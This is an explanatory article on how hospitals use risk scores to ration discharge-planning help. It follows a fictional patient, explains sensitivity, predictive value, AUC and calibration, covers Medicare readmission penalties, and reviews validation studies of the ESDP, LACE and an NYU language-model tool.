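# Clinical risk scores and human override in hospital discharge planning

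## How a hospital plans a discharge and where a risk score enters

Discharge planning begins during a hospital stay, when staff arrange where a patient will go next and what care, equipment and follow-up the patient will have. Many patients need only a prescription, written instructions and an appointment with their own doctor. Others need a bed in a nursing facility, oxygen at home, or a daily visitor who will notice if they stop eating. Staff do not have time to plan this extensively for everyone, so some hospitals calculate a risk score from the electronic health record and use it to decide who gets more help. Staff can override the score by departing from its assignment.

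Federal rules require American hospitals to plan discharges, but practice elsewhere can be looser. In *Framework and components for effective discharge planning system*, Yam, Wong and colleagues (2012) described planning in Hong Kong as piecemeal and presented a draft framework to 24 doctors, nurses, physiotherapists, occupational therapists and medical social workers for their views. The draft had five stages: initial screening, planning, coordination, the discharge itself, and follow-up. American hospitals follow roughly the same order.

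### One patient, from admission to the first month at home

Mrs Alder is a fictional patient. She is 79, lives alone on the second floor of a building without a lift, and arrives through the emergency department with pneumonia. She takes two medicines and last stayed in a hospital nine years ago.

A ward nurse assesses the patient first. The nurse asks how she managed washing, dressing and walking before she fell ill, compares that with what she can do now, and asks who could help her at home. The nurse then decides what to record and whether to alert anyone. This step often runs late. Only 42% of the Hong Kong panel thought it workable to screen patients for risk within 24 hours of admission, and 29% thought it workable to have a care plan in that time. They blamed shortages of staff, skills and time, especially at weekends and over long holidays. The panel reached agreement only after the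 organisers reworded some statements to allow more flexibility.

Meanwhile the record system calculates a score. Managers chose the model and its cut-offs beforehand, so ward staff make no decisions at this step. *Implementation and Continuous Monitoring of an Electronic Health Record Embedded Readmissions Clinical* (Gallagher, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) describes how this works at Duke University Health System, a group of three hospitals in North Carolina. Every four hours, a commercial model rates each inpatient's risk of readmission (an unplanned return to hospital as an inpatient, usually within 30 days) from 0 to 100. It uses age, diagnoses, laboratory results, medicines, orders and earlier use of care. Doctors and case managers see the score on their patient lists in red, yellow or green.

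Suppose Mrs Alder's hospital has the same arrangement. She scores 11, which is green. The hospital uses the colour to assign her a planning tier (routine, moderate or intensive), which sets how much planning help she gets. Green means routine, so she will leave with instructions and no case manager.

A case manager is the nurse or social worker who coordinates a patient's discharge and the services after it. At Duke the job covers referrals to rehabilitation and home health nursing, equipment, help with medicines, transport and links to community services. Some case managers work with one clinical team, whose patients may be spread across the building, while others cover a single unit. This probably matters for someone like Mrs Alder, because a case manager based on her unit has more chances to hear about her from the nurses.

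The first override happens on her second day. The ward nurse notices that she cannot get from bed to chair alone and asks the case manager to see her despite the green score. The case manager interviews her, phones her daughter, who lives four hours away, and moves her to the intensive tier.

To make room, the case manager looks again at a patient in the next bay. Mr Boyd, also fictional, is 68 and has heart failure. He takes fourteen medicines and has been admitted four times in the past year. He scores 38, which is red. But he walks without help, lives with his wife, and already gets a weekly call from a heart failure nurse. The case manager judges that the intensive service would duplicate that call and takes him off her list.

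On the third day the doctor, nurse, case manager, physiotherapist and social worker meet to review the ward's patients. A second tool, which predicts where patients will go after discharge, has listed home with visiting nurses as Mrs Alder's likely destination. The physiotherapist reports that she can walk twenty metres with a frame but cannot climb stairs. The team recommends two weeks in a skilled nursing facility instead. The doctor writes the order and Mrs Alder accepts, though she could have refused. The facility can also decline her, and her insurer may have to approve the stay.

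According to Dobson, Davanzo and El-Gamil (2015), in *Private-Sector Hospital Discharge Tools*, a report for the American Hospital Association, about 40% of patients in traditional Medicare received post-acute care after leaving hospital, such as care in a nursing facility, rehabilitation or home health nursing. They found that the first setting after hospital largely shaped both the later services and what Medicare paid for the whole episode.

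The last step is follow-up. For their highest-risk general medicine patients, Duke's teams can arrange a pharmacist's check of the medicines before discharge, a phone call within 48 hours, a clinic visit within seven days and a referral to intensive case management. Staff can still add help after discharge, because whoever makes the call decides whether a worrying answer needs a visit. Mrs Alder's nursing facility plans a second discharge, to her flat. The 30-day readmission period started when she left the hospital, so nearly half of it has passed by the time she gets home.

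### Three things a score may predict

Mrs Alder and Mr Boyd get opposite results because hospitals use scores that predict different events. Some scores estimate whether someone will have to arrange services before the patient can safely leave, some estimate where the patient will go after discharge, and others, like Duke's, estimate the risk of readmission.

Mr Boyd has a high risk of readmission because he has heart failure and has been admitted four times recently. Planning cannot cure his heart failure, but he needs few arrangements and will almost certainly go home. Mrs Alder has had one treatable infection and has hardly any hospital history, so a readmission model would probably give her a low score. Her discharge is harder to plan because she has to manage a flight of stairs and lives alone, and a model without data on either cannot take them into account.

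For some time, hospitals have built discharge planning tools for different purposes. Of the five that Dobson and colleagues examined, three were for placing patients in post-acute care, one was for reducing readmissions and one was for managing the transition. One of the placement tools, the Cleveland Clinic's "Six Clicks", measures how well a patient can move. The hospitals commonly reported difficulty choosing a primary objective and resisting the temptation to make one tool cover everything.

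When a hospital assigns case managers by readmission score, it uses a prediction of who will be readmitted to predict who needs a case manager. This makes it harder to judge whether an override was right. If Mrs Alder stays out of hospital for 30 days, her low score was accurate, but the nurse who overrode it may also have been right, because she was judging whether Mrs Alder needed a case manager.

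### What the accuracy figures mean

Researchers usually judge these scores by four measures. The invented figures below show how each works. A hospital discharges 100 patients, places the 25 with the highest scores in a high-risk group, and waits 30 days.

| Risk group | Patients | Readmissions predicted | Readmissions observed | Not readmitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 25 | 8 | 6 | 19 |
| Medium | 25 | 2 | 3 | 22 |
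| Low | 50 | 2 | 3 | 47 |
| All | 100 | 12 | 12 | 88 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the score flags. Twelve patients came back and six of them were in the high group, so sensitivity is 50%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who go on to have the outcome, which here is 6 of 25, or 24%. Raising one measure tends to lower the other. If the hospital also flagged the medium group, it would catch nine of the twelve (75%), but only nine of its 50 flagged patients (18%) would return.

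The AUC, or C-statistic, is the probability that a score ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who does not. It does not depend on the cutoff the hospital chooses. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect. Pairing each of the 12 patients who returned with each of the 88 who did not makes 1,056 pairs. The patient who returned was in the higher group in 555 pairs, and both patients were in the same group in another 321, each of which counts as half. The AUC is therefore (555 + 160.5) ÷ 1,056, or about 0.68.

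Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and the rates later observed. Here the predicted and observed totals are both twelve, but the predicted risk was too high for the high group and too low for the other two. The AUC does not measure calibration because it depends only on how the predictions rank patients, and halving every predicted risk would leave that ranking unchanged.

Duke's real results are close to the invented ones. Across the three hospitals, Gallagher and colleagues report an AUC of 0.716 to 0.760 for all adult patients and 0.676 to 0.695 in general medicine, with good calibration. Between 21.7% and 24.8% of high-risk patients returned, compared with 10% to 12% of all patients. Flagged patients were therefore roughly twice as likely to return as patients overall, though about three in four did not.

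Some of those three may have stayed out of the hospital because a case manager helped them. A validation study that compares scores with outcomes still counts them as false alarms. None of the four measures estimates predicted benefit, which is how much a given service would lower a patient's risk. Mr Boyd, for example, may have a high risk that services would barely lower.

### Why hospitals ration planning help

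Duke based its high-risk cut-off on available staff time. Case managers and clinicians estimated that they could deliver the extra services for 25% of discharges, so the hospitals defined "high risk" as the top 25% of scores, "medium" as the next 25% and "low" as the rest. On the 0-to-100 scale, the cut-offs were 21 and 14. The software needed fixed cut-offs, so a working group met every quarter to check that they still divided patients in the intended shares.

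Whether a patient is labeled "high risk" at Duke therefore depends as much on the hospital's capacity as on the patient. Someone who scores 20 falls just below the cutoff there but might qualify at a hospital with more case managers.

Money also affects which patients a hospital worries about. Medicare is the public insurance for Americans aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. Since October 2012, the federal agency that runs it, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), has cut payments to hospitals with too many readmissions. CMS's *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* covers patients treated for heart attack, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, heart failure or pneumonia, and those who have coronary bypass surgery or a planned hip or knee replacement. An unplanned return within 30 days counts against the first hospital whatever the new diagnosis, even if a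 different hospital readmits the patient. If Mrs Alder breaks her hip in the nursing facility on day twelve and a hospital admits her, her return counts as a pneumonia readmission. Duke's own monitoring, by contrast, picked up only returns to Duke hospitals.

For each of the six groups CMS works out an excess readmission ratio. The top of the fraction is the readmission rate predicted from the hospital's own performance with its own patients; the bottom is the rate to expect if an average hospital had treated similar patients. CMS then compares the hospital with the median of a peer group that has a similar proportion of patients on both Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. Health Policy Alternatives (2026), a consultancy that summarised the current payment rule, gives the final step:

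payment factor = 1 − (payments for excess readmissions ÷ payments for all discharges), but never below 0.97

If a hospital has $50 million in such payments and CMS attributes $400,000 of that to excess readmissions, its factor is 0.992 and it loses 0.8%. The factor cannot fall below 0.97, so the most a hospital can lose is 3%. CMS applies the cut to the base payment for every traditional Medicare inpatient stay in the fiscal year, so excess pneumonia readmissions also reduce what Medicare pays the hospital for treating a stroke. Maryland hospitals are exempt under a separate agreement.

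Two rules changed for fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. ACDIS's *FY 2026 IPPS final rule released* reports that the six measures now include patients in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, and that the measuring period has fallen from three years to two. The new period ran from 1 July 2023 to 30 June 2025, according to EL SOL News' *Veintidós hospitales de CT afrontan recortes en pagos de Medicare* (2026). BDO's *5 Key Updates in the Medicare FY26 IPPS and LTCH PPS Final* explains that Medicare Advantage patients count towards the readmission rates but not towards the dollar amounts in the formula.

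CMS penalised 2,334 hospitals this year (Scheetz, 2026, *CMS penalizes 2,334 hospitals for high readmissions*). That is about 80% of hospitals, up from 78% the year before (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *Medicare penalizes more hospitals for readmissions*). A penalty is therefore weak evidence that a hospital plans discharges badly. CMS compares each hospital with the median of its peer group, so about half the group does worse than the median on any one condition, and most hospitals are assessed on several. Most penalties are also small. Before the final figures came out, CMS estimated the average at 0.48% of a penalised hospital's payments, and the largest cut in Connecticut this year was 1.69%.

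A seventh group, patients treated for sepsis, will affect payments from fiscal year 2030. Health Policy Alternatives gives the measuring period for that year as 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2028, so sepsis patients who go home now already count toward those payments.

The programme penalises hospitals only for readmissions. If a hospital sends Mrs Alder home to stairs she cannot climb, it loses no money under the programme unless she is readmitted.

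### Three kinds of override and three human checks

Staff can add a patient to a service, as the nurse and case manager did for Mrs Alder, or remove a patient from one, as they did with Mr Boyd. They can also change where a patient goes, as the team did when it chose a nursing facility over home. Dobson and colleagues concluded that discharge tools must leave room for clinical judgement, and all five tools in their study did so.

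Each kind of override is hard to check. If staff add a patient to a service and the patient does well, nobody can tell from that one case whether the help was necessary. If they remove a patient who later returns to the hospital, the decision looks like a mistake, but the service might not have prevented the return. Changing a patient's destination alters their care, risks and costs at once, and the record doesn't show how they would have done at the other destination.

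Hospitals do not rely only on an alert nurse to start an override. They have three more regular checks:

- A consult trigger is a finding or rule that calls in a specialist, such as a social worker, whatever the patient's score.
- Social-needs questions ask about housing, food, transport and caregivers, and an answer that reveals a gap puts a social-needs flag in the record.
- At a team meeting, staff from several professions compare what they know about each patient and can change the tier or the destination.

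## Validation studies of scores that predict who needs planning help

Mrs Alder started on the routine tier because her hospital used a score that predicts readmission. Mayo Clinic, a hospital group based in Minnesota, built a score that instead estimates whether staff will refer a patient to a discharge planner, Mayo's name for a case manager. This score, the Early Screen for Discharge Planning (ESDP), takes one to three minutes, and nurses can complete it soon after admission.

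### Four items and a cutoff of 10

Lewis, Phillips and Kittle, in *Optimizing the Electronic Health Record (EHR) to Implement Evidence-Based Practice*, print the points with the permission of Diane Holland, the Mayo nurse researcher who led the screen's development:

| Item | Finding | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 18 to 44 | 0 |
| | 45 to 64 | 4 |
| | 65 to 79 | 6 |
| | 80 or over | 8 |
| Disability | None of significance | 0 |
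| | Slight | 3 |
| | Moderate or greater | 9 |
| Living situation | Alone, in own house or apartment | 3 |
| Walking limitation | Yes | 3 |

Total scores range from 0 to 23. Patients rate their own walking, and staff grade disability on the Rankin scale, which was devised for stroke patients.

A 70-year-old who lives alone and has no recorded disability or walking limitation gets 6 points for age and 3 for living alone, one short of the 10 needed to bring in a case manager. Mrs Alder, at 79, would also score 9 if nobody asked about her walking. If she told the nurse she had trouble walking, she would score 12. Even with no walking limitation recorded, she would qualify at 80 with 11 points, though her health might not have changed. Mr Boyd, whose readmission score was red, gets 6 points for being 68 and none for living with his wife and walking without help. Even if a nurse recorded a slight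 disability from his heart failure, he would score only 9.

Sources disagree about whether a score of exactly 10 meets the cutoff. Medical Algorithms, a reference site for clinical formulas, gives the cutoff as above 10, while QxMD's *Mayo Early Screen for Discharge Planning*, an online calculator, gives it as 10 or above. Holland's own papers support 10 or above. In *Targeting Hospitalized Patients for Early Discharge Planning Intervention*, Holland, Knafl and Bowles use "10 or greater", and the registration of a later study, Mayo Clinic's *Early Screen for Discharge Planning in Community Hospitals*, defines a low score as 9 or below. The "above 10" cutoff may come from a typo. In *ESDP in Community Hospitals*, the final report of that later study, Holland labels a group of 115 patients ">10" in a table but describes the same 115 in the text as scoring 10 or greater, so the ">" was probably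 meant to be "≥".

The disagreement affects only patients who score exactly 10. They are all aged 45 to 64 and have two of the three findings worth 3 points each: slight disability, living alone and a walking limitation.

According to QxMD, the odds of using planning services rise by 22% with each point. A patient with 10 points therefore has only slightly higher odds than a patient with 9, but because of the cutoff, the first goes to a case manager and the second gets routine planning. Moderate disability adds 9 points, which multiplies the odds by about six. The disability item counts most, and it depends on a nurse's judgement in the first day or so, when an ill patient may be hard to assess.

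Older patients also need fewer other findings to qualify. Anyone over 80 qualifies with one further finding, but a 40-year-old who lives alone, has a slight disability and has trouble walking gets 9 points and does not qualify.

The four items cannot register several common needs, except where these happen to show up as disability:

- poor memory or judgement
- a spouse at home who is too frail to help, since only people who live alone get points
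- homelessness, since the points for living alone go to people in a house or apartment
- stairs, food, money, or a way to get home
- new tasks such as injections, a catheter or an ostomy (a surgical opening for waste)
- depression or fear of going home
- children or a sick relative who depend on the patient

Some of the needs that the ESDP leaves out are common. *Examining the Effectiveness of the Discharge Plan Model*, a pilot study of 23 South Korean cancer patients, used the ESDP, and the average score was apparently 5.04. Nine of the patients needed help with a social need, most often care for another family member. *Predictive validation of a questionnaire for the assessment of social care needs* describes an eight-item score that a hospital in Treviso, Italy, tried on 416 patients with an average age of 88. Its questions cover children, other caregivers, living conditions and cognitive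 impairment, so a longer screen can pick up at least some of what the ESDP misses.

### How closely the score matched referrals

In *Development and validation of a screen for specialized discharge planning services* (2006), Holland and four colleagues followed 991 adults admitted to two hospitals in a Midwestern city in 1998. They tested whether 24 variables suggested by earlier literature predicted a documented referral to specialised planning staff. Age, disability, living alone and self-rated walking limitation together predicted referral, and the researchers converted the weights of these four variables into points for the screen.

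The resulting cutoff identified patients whom staff had referred with a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 78% in that sample. The team then tried the screen on 303 patients admitted in 2002 and reported that it worked equally well. Holland and colleagues later gave slightly lower validation figures, a sensitivity of 69% and a specificity of 76%, which means that about three in ten referred patients had low scores.

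Another reported sensitivity is 79%, which Lewis and colleagues give for a score of 10 or greater. Medical Algorithms lists the 75% sensitivity at a cutoff one point higher than the cutoff for 79%, so the original 75% may describe a slightly stricter rule than the one hospitals now use. The AUC was 0.84 in the first sample and 0.82 in the second.

Those AUCs are higher than that of Duke's readmission model, but referral and readmission are different kinds of outcome. A nurse can see that a patient is old, disabled and alone and may refer the patient for those reasons, while readmission depends on much that nobody can see on the first day.

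### What patients reported after going home

Holland and colleagues surveyed patients to find out whether high scorers struggled more at home, which cannot be determined from referrals. They enrolled 260 adults on two medical and two surgical wards of a hospital with more than 800 beds, scored each one soon after admission, and did not show the scores to the staff. Six to ten days after discharge, they posted a questionnaire to those who had gone home, and 195 returned it. A "problem" on the questionnaire was any difficulty or worry, such as being unable to shower alone. An "unmet need" was a problem for which the patient did not have enough help.

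Holland later repeated the test at a 304-bed community hospital in Eau Claire, Wisconsin. *Validating Performance of a Hospital Discharge Planning Decision Tool in Community Hospitals* (Holland, 2017) reports on 222 patients, of whom 148 completed the study. Its results are average percentages, while the academic hospital's results are average counts of problems and needs.

| Result | Academic hospital | Community hospital |
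|---|---|---|
| Patients scoring 10 or more | 23% | 52% |
| Problems, high scorers | 16.3 | 34.1% |
| Problems, low scorers | 12.2 | 26.3% |
| Unmet needs, high scorers | 4.9 | 10.0% |
| Unmet needs, low scorers | 4.3 | 12.1% |

In both hospitals, high scorers had more problems, chiefly with personal care, housework and moving about. This is useful but unsurprising, because the screen covers disability and walking, and the questionnaire, completed a week or two later, covers stairs, shopping and washing. Psychological problems, which none of the screen's four items measures, averaged 1.7 among both high and low scorers at the academic hospital.

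Neither study found a significant difference in unmet needs between high and low scorers. At the academic hospital, this is probably because roughly two-thirds of the unmet needs in each group were for information, such as details about medicines or appointments. Patients can leave hospital without this information whatever their age or walking ability. High and low scorers also both averaged 1.4 unmet needs when information needs were excluded. Some high scorers presumably had family who could manage, and eleven of the 45 high scorers had seen a discharge planner, who may have arranged enough help to eliminate any difference.

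In the text of the community study, high scorers reported more unmet needs than low scorers, but in its table they reported fewer. The final report contains the same contradiction. The text also reverses the table's figures for personal care in the two groups. Somebody seems to have swapped the groups, but the published figures do not show at which stage. Whichever direction is correct, the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12), so the study does not support the idea that the ESDP finds patients who go without help.

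More than half of the community hospital's sample scored 10 or above, perhaps because these patients were older. The hospital admits about 10,500 adults a year, so if the sample was typical, staff would need to do about 15 full evaluations a day. At the academic hospital's rate, they would need to do fewer than seven. Duke set its cutoff by the number of patients its staff could serve, whereas the ESDP's cutoff came from a statistical curve and does not account for staffing.

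Both studies excluded people with known cognitive impairment, because patients had to describe their own needs, and both followed up only people who went home. These exclusions remove many of the hardest discharges. The community study does give limited data on them. Of the 31 patients who had expected to go home but went to a nursing facility instead, eight had low scores.

### Low scorers who still needed help

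At the academic hospital, staff called in a discharge planner for 19 of the 195 patients who answered the questionnaire. Only 5% of low scorers saw a planner, compared with 24% of high scorers, but low scorers were so numerous that they made up 8 of the 19 referrals.

Holland had noticed such patients while developing the screen. In *Research to separate DP outcome, process goals*, a Relias Media interview from her doctoral years, she described a young woman who had flown to Mayo for treatment and wanted to drive home. The woman needed help finding a van, and the planning service first noted this on the day of discharge. "I would have called a car rental place," Holland said. She suspected that patients like this looked to others to manage their health, and she was adding a "health motivation" variable to see whether it improved the screen. The published version has only the original four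 items.

A simpler explanation of the case is that the team assumed the woman could get home, and apparently nobody asked until she was leaving. Asking about transport on the first day would have revealed the problem whether or not she was the sort of person to ring a rental company. Holland attributes the gap to the patient rather than to the assessment. One anecdote cannot show which explanation is right, but only the simpler one gives staff something to do at admission.

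### Scores that predict a long stay or a post-acute bed

Other tools predict a different outcome. The 1992 Blaylock index identifies older patients at risk of long stays and frequent readmissions, according to Holland. A long stay does not reliably show that a patient needed planning help. One patient may stay three weeks because an infection clears slowly, and another because nobody looked for a nursing-facility bed until day ten. In the second case, poor planning caused the outcome that the index predicts.

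A score from Geneva predicts discharge to a post-acute facility. Its designers mainly wanted to avoid missing patients who would go to one. *A predictive score to identify hospitalized patients' risk of discharge* reports a sensitivity of 87%, and 91% of patients below the cutoff did not go to a facility. Prioritizing sensitivity led to false alarms, as 37% of patients in the derivation group who scored 8 points or more did not go to a facility.

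The Geneva researchers defended those false alarms, arguing that an early warning could bring in planning staff sooner and might even spare some patients the transfer. That is plausible, but a patient who got home with the warning's help would count as a false alarm, as happens with readmission scores. Geneva patients stayed 11.3 days on average, much longer than North American patients, which gave staff more time to act on a warning.

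How many false alarms a hospital can tolerate depends on the consequences of each one. Holland criticised a checklist from the Society of Hospital Medicine on this ground. The checklist suggests action if a patient has any one of seven risk factors, including depression, taking many medicines and a recent hospital stay. Nearly every inpatient has at least one. Such a screen misses few people but does not help a case manager choose whom to see first.

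### A language model that condenses the admission note

The ESDP uses four facts because a nurse has to enter them. Doctors' admission notes hold far more, including remarks about who lives at home and how the patient manages there, but in free text among much else. NYU Langone Health's *Faster Discharge Planning Has Potential to Reduce Patient Stress* describes a 2026 method for using those notes to predict who will go to a skilled nursing facility. It has two steps:

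1. A large language model takes the long "history and physical" note written at admission and extracts what it contains on seven risk factors, such as living situation and ability to perform daily tasks. The result is a short "risk snapshot", 94% shorter than the note.
2. A second model uses the snapshot to predict whether the patient will go to a skilled nursing facility or home.

The researchers trained nine candidate models on records from 3,000 general medicine patients and tested them on records from another 1,000, whose destinations were already known. The models predicted more accurately from snapshots than from full notes. This may be partly because nearly all the full notes were too long for the models to process.

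The best model reportedly reached 88 percent accuracy. A later account from NYU Langone Health presents this as accuracy in choosing between two destinations, facility or home. Taken literally, the figure means that the model placed 880 of the 1,000 test patients correctly. The study appeared in *npj Health Systems*, but neither account of it gives the sensitivity, positive predictive value or AUC. People sometimes call an AUC "accuracy" too, but an AUC of 0.88 would not mean that the model placed 88 percent of patients correctly.

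If the 88% figure is the share of patients the model classified correctly, it is less impressive than it sounds. About 15% of NYU Langone's inpatients go to skilled nursing facilities. If the test group had the same mix, predicting "home" for every patient would be right 85% of the time but would identify nobody who needed a facility. An accuracy of 88% means 120 errors per 1,000 patients. The model could have found all 150 patients who went to a facility and raised 120 false alarms, or it could have found only 30 of them and raised no false alarms.

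Nurse case managers also reviewed the snapshots, without seeing the model's predictions, and judged whether each patient went to a nursing facility. They were 13.5 times more likely to flag a patient if the model had given that patient a high-risk score. Hiding the predictions kept the nurses from simply agreeing with the model, but both relied on the same snapshots. If the language model had left out a daughter who was ready to move in, neither the nurses nor the predictive model would have had that information. The review therefore supports the claim that a snapshot contains usable information, but it does not test whether the snapshot was complete or whether a facility was the right place for the patient.

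The most predictive terms were "nursing home" and "SAR" (subacute rehabilitation), both of which refer to a skilled nursing facility. "Weakness", "fall" and "dementia" were also strong predictors. A doctor may write "nursing home" because the patient already lives in one, or because a return home already looks doubtful. In such cases the prediction would repeat what the admitting doctor already knew. That can still save time if the case manager has not read the note, but it is less useful than identifying a patient nobody had thought about.

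NYU Langone's record system now offers the tool as an option for internal medicine patients. Each prediction expires after five days so that staff do not rely on outdated information. A newer version also draws on notes from the emergency department, physical therapists and wound care nurses. William Small, the study's first author, hopes to run a randomised trial that shows the prediction for some patients and hides it for others.

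### When past referrals stand in for need

All these scores share a weakness in how the correct answer was defined. The ESDP's developers had no record of which patients needed a discharge planner in 1998, so they used records of which patients were referred to one. They therefore counted any patient whom staff overlooked as not needing help. A score built on such data tends to repeat staff's referral habits.

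Holland argued in the Relias Media interview for using referrals as the outcome because length of stay and readmission depend on every later step of planning, which makes them weak measures of whether screening, the first step, worked. In her view, a screen should be judged by whether it leads to a proper assessment. This is a fair objection to using readmissions, but it justifies using referrals only if staff were referring the right patients.

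Holland and colleagues themselves give grounds for doubt, citing research showing that ward nurses overestimate what patients can do and how much skilled help is available at home. Patients who "look fine", or who persuade a nurse that they need nothing, miss out on referrals. At the hospital they studied, nurses usually asked three or four questions about the patient's independence, previous home and likely need for formal services. Three of the ESDP's four items cover similar topics. If nurses assessed patients in much the same way in 1998, the screen is partly a standard version of their own quick check.

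Relying on staff referrals can distort a validation study. Suppose 100 patients need a case manager, 60 because they are frail and 40 because of trouble with housing, transport or caregivers. In this example, staff are good at noticing frailty and poor at noticing the other problems, so a score built on their referrals also identifies frail patients well and the others poorly.

| Reason for needing help | Patients | Referred by staff | Flagged by the score | Both referred and flagged |
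|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frailty | 60 | 48 | 56 | 45 |
| Housing, transport or caregivers | 40 | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| All | 100 | 56 | 66 | 47 |

In a validation study that used referrals as the outcome, the score flagged 47 of the 56 referred patients, a sensitivity of 84%. Its sensitivity for actual need was 66%. Testing the score on new patients at the same hospital would not reveal this difference, because the same staff would overlook the same kinds of people.

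The example also shows that a score trained on referrals can correct lapses by staff who usually notice a problem, but does much less about problems that staff seldom notice. Staff overlooked 12 frail patients, perhaps on busy shifts, and the score flags 11 of them. It flags only 8 of the 32 overlooked patients with other needs.

The actual studies are consistent with this account but don't prove it. Patients with high ESDP scores reported more trouble with washing, housework and moving about, so the score reflects patients' difficulties and not just nurses' habits. It did not identify patients with more unmet needs. In *The Utility of Mayo Clinic's Early Screen for Discharge Planning (ESDP) Tool*, Socwell, Kanagasaba and Pope (2022) reviewed seven studies, rated five of them good, and concluded that the tool correctly identifies adults who require referral. For the original study, "received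 a referral" would be more accurate than "require referral". The reviewers also called for more research on special groups of patients and on whether the score predicts length of stay, readmission or destination.

The same problem affects other tools. *Improving the post-acute care discharge score (PACD) by adding patients’ self-care abilities* added a ten-item self-care index to a post-acute score. In an earlier study of 620 patients, that index had a sensitivity of 85.5% and a specificity of 92.3%, but the outcome was whether a nursing case manager became involved. The Geneva and NYU scores predict where patients went, which depends not only on need but also on free beds, insurers and what families will accept. If Mrs Alder had refused the nursing facility and gone home despite the stairs, a model trained on her record would treat her as a patient who could go home.

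At Mayo's hospital in Phoenix, a score of 10 or more automatically sends a consult to the case managers. Lewis and colleagues report that in three successive quarters of 2017, 81.3%, 78.0% and 73.8% of the patients with these scores needed a case manager's intervention. They call this sensitivity and find it consistent with the original study's 79%, but it is positive predictive value, because it is calculated only from patients who scored 10 or more.

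In the earlier academic study, where staff did not see the scores, only 24% of high scorers saw a discharge planner. Some of the difference must come from the patients and the hospital. But a case manager who receives a consult has a reason to look for something to arrange, and usually finds it, so flagging a patient can help create the need that is later counted as evidence that the flag was correct. To measure sensitivity, the Phoenix staff would also have to assess patients who scored below 10. Lewis and colleagues list a review of low scorers with discharge needs among their next steps.

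## Validation studies of scores that predict readmission

The ESDP's developers had to treat staff referrals as the correct answer. Readmission is a firmer outcome because whether a patient returned within 30 days does not depend on the ward staff's opinion. Researchers can also test a readmission score on hundreds of thousands of past discharges. In the studies below, the scores rank patients better than chance, but the cutoffs that hospitals use miss about 40% to 85% of readmissions.

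### The LACE index

van Walraven, Dhalla and colleagues (2010), in *Derivation and validation of an index to predict early death or unplanned readmission*, followed 4,812 medical and surgical patients who went home from 11 hospitals in Ontario. They collected 48 variables and checked a month later who had died or had an unplanned readmission. This had happened to 385 patients, or 8%. The researchers built their index on half the sample, where only four variables predicted the outcome independently. The initials of the four give the index its name.

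| Item | Finding | Points |
|---|---|---|
| L: length of stay | Under 1 day | 0 |
| | 1, 2 or 3 days | 1, 2 or 3 |
| | 4 to 6 days | 4 |
| | 7 to 13 days | 5 |
| | 14 days or more | 7 |
| A: acute admission | Yes | 3 |
| C: comorbidity (Charlson score) | 0, 1, 2 or 3 | 0, 1, 2 or 3 |
| | 4 or more | 5 |
| E: emergency visits in the past six months | 0, 1, 2 or 3 | 0, 1, 2 or 3 |
| | 4 or more | 4 |

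The Charlson score adds up points for a patient's long-term illnesses. For example, a past heart attack counts for 1 point, heart failure for 2, dementia for 3 and metastatic cancer for 6.

Suppose Mr Boyd's only Charlson condition is heart failure and he went to an emergency department twice in the past six months. He gets 3 points for an emergency admission, 2 for heart failure and 2 for the visits. If he stays six days, he gets another 4, for a total of 11. Assuming Mrs Alder has no Charlson conditions, she gets 3 points for her emergency admission and another 4 if she stays five days, for a total of 7.

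A formula converts the total into a risk of death or unplanned readmission:

risk = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a + b × score))

The published risks rise from 2.0% at a score of 0 to 43.7% at a score of 19, which implies an intercept a of about −3.9 and a slope b of about 0.19. Each extra point therefore raises the odds by about 21%. Mr Boyd's expected risk is 14.4% and Mrs Alder's is 7.3%.

LACE and the ESDP have no items in common. The Ontario researchers tested living alone, but it could hardly help predict death or readmission, since 24.4% of the patients who died or were readmitted lived alone, compared with 23.3% of the others. Patients who depended on someone for a daily activity such as washing were more likely to die or be readmitted, but dependence also failed to meet the criteria for the final model. Its importance may be understated in this sample, because the study included only people who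 had a telephone, were cognitively intact and did not live in a nursing home, and nearly 95% of them were independent. Still, the result supports the distinction between Mrs Alder's problem and Mr Boyd's, because the facts that make a discharge hard to arrange were mostly not the ones that predicted readmission.

When van Walraven and colleagues applied the LACE index to the records of one million other Ontario patients, its AUC for predicting death or readmission was 0.684. In the original sample, LACE predicted deaths (0.793) better than readmissions (0.679), so a hospital that uses it to prevent readmissions should expect an AUC of around 0.68. The researchers recommended it for research and quality assurance rather than for decision-making until someone had validated it on data collected directly from patients.

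Hospitals and researchers often treat a LACE score of 10 or more as high risk. *Applicability of a previously validated readmission predictive index in medical patients in Singapore* describes 127,550 patients, 16% of whom scored that high. Of these, 18.4% had an unplanned readmission within 30 days, compared with 4.9% of the rest. Because the high-risk group was small, it accounted for only about 41% of all readmissions.

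A higher cutoff misses more readmissions. In *Evaluating the predictive strength of the LACE index*, the readmission rate rose from 15.8% at a score of 10 to 34.3% at 11, which suggested 11 as a cutoff. However, only 5.5% of hospital stays scored 11 or more, and they accounted for 1,795 of the 7,107 readmissions, about a quarter. A cutoff of 7 would have caught 68% of readmissions, but it would have flagged 29% of stays, and fewer than one in five of those would have led to a readmission.

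### An input that nobody knows on the first day

Discharge planning should start soon after admission, but LACE uses the length of the whole stay. If staff count the days so far, Mr Boyd has 8 points on his first day, 9 on his second and 10 on his third. With a cutoff of 10, he becomes high-risk on the day of the team meeting, even if his heart failure has not changed. Staff could enter an expected length of stay instead, but the score would then depend partly on their guess. A patient who is well enough to leave but has to wait for a nursing-facility bed also gains points, because the index does not distinguish time spent waiting from time spent recovering.

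LACE uses the length of the current stay, which is not known until discharge. *Assessing the Performance of a Modified LACE Index (LACE-rt) to Predict Unplanned Readmission* (El Morr, Ginsburg and colleagues, 2017) describes how managers adopting LACE at a 426-bed community hospital in Toronto replaced this measure with the length of any previous stay in the last 30 days, so that nurses could calculate the score at once. Across 3,855 admissions, the modified index had an AUC of 0.632, and 23.9% of patients who scored 10 or more were readmitted, compared with 10.6% of the others.

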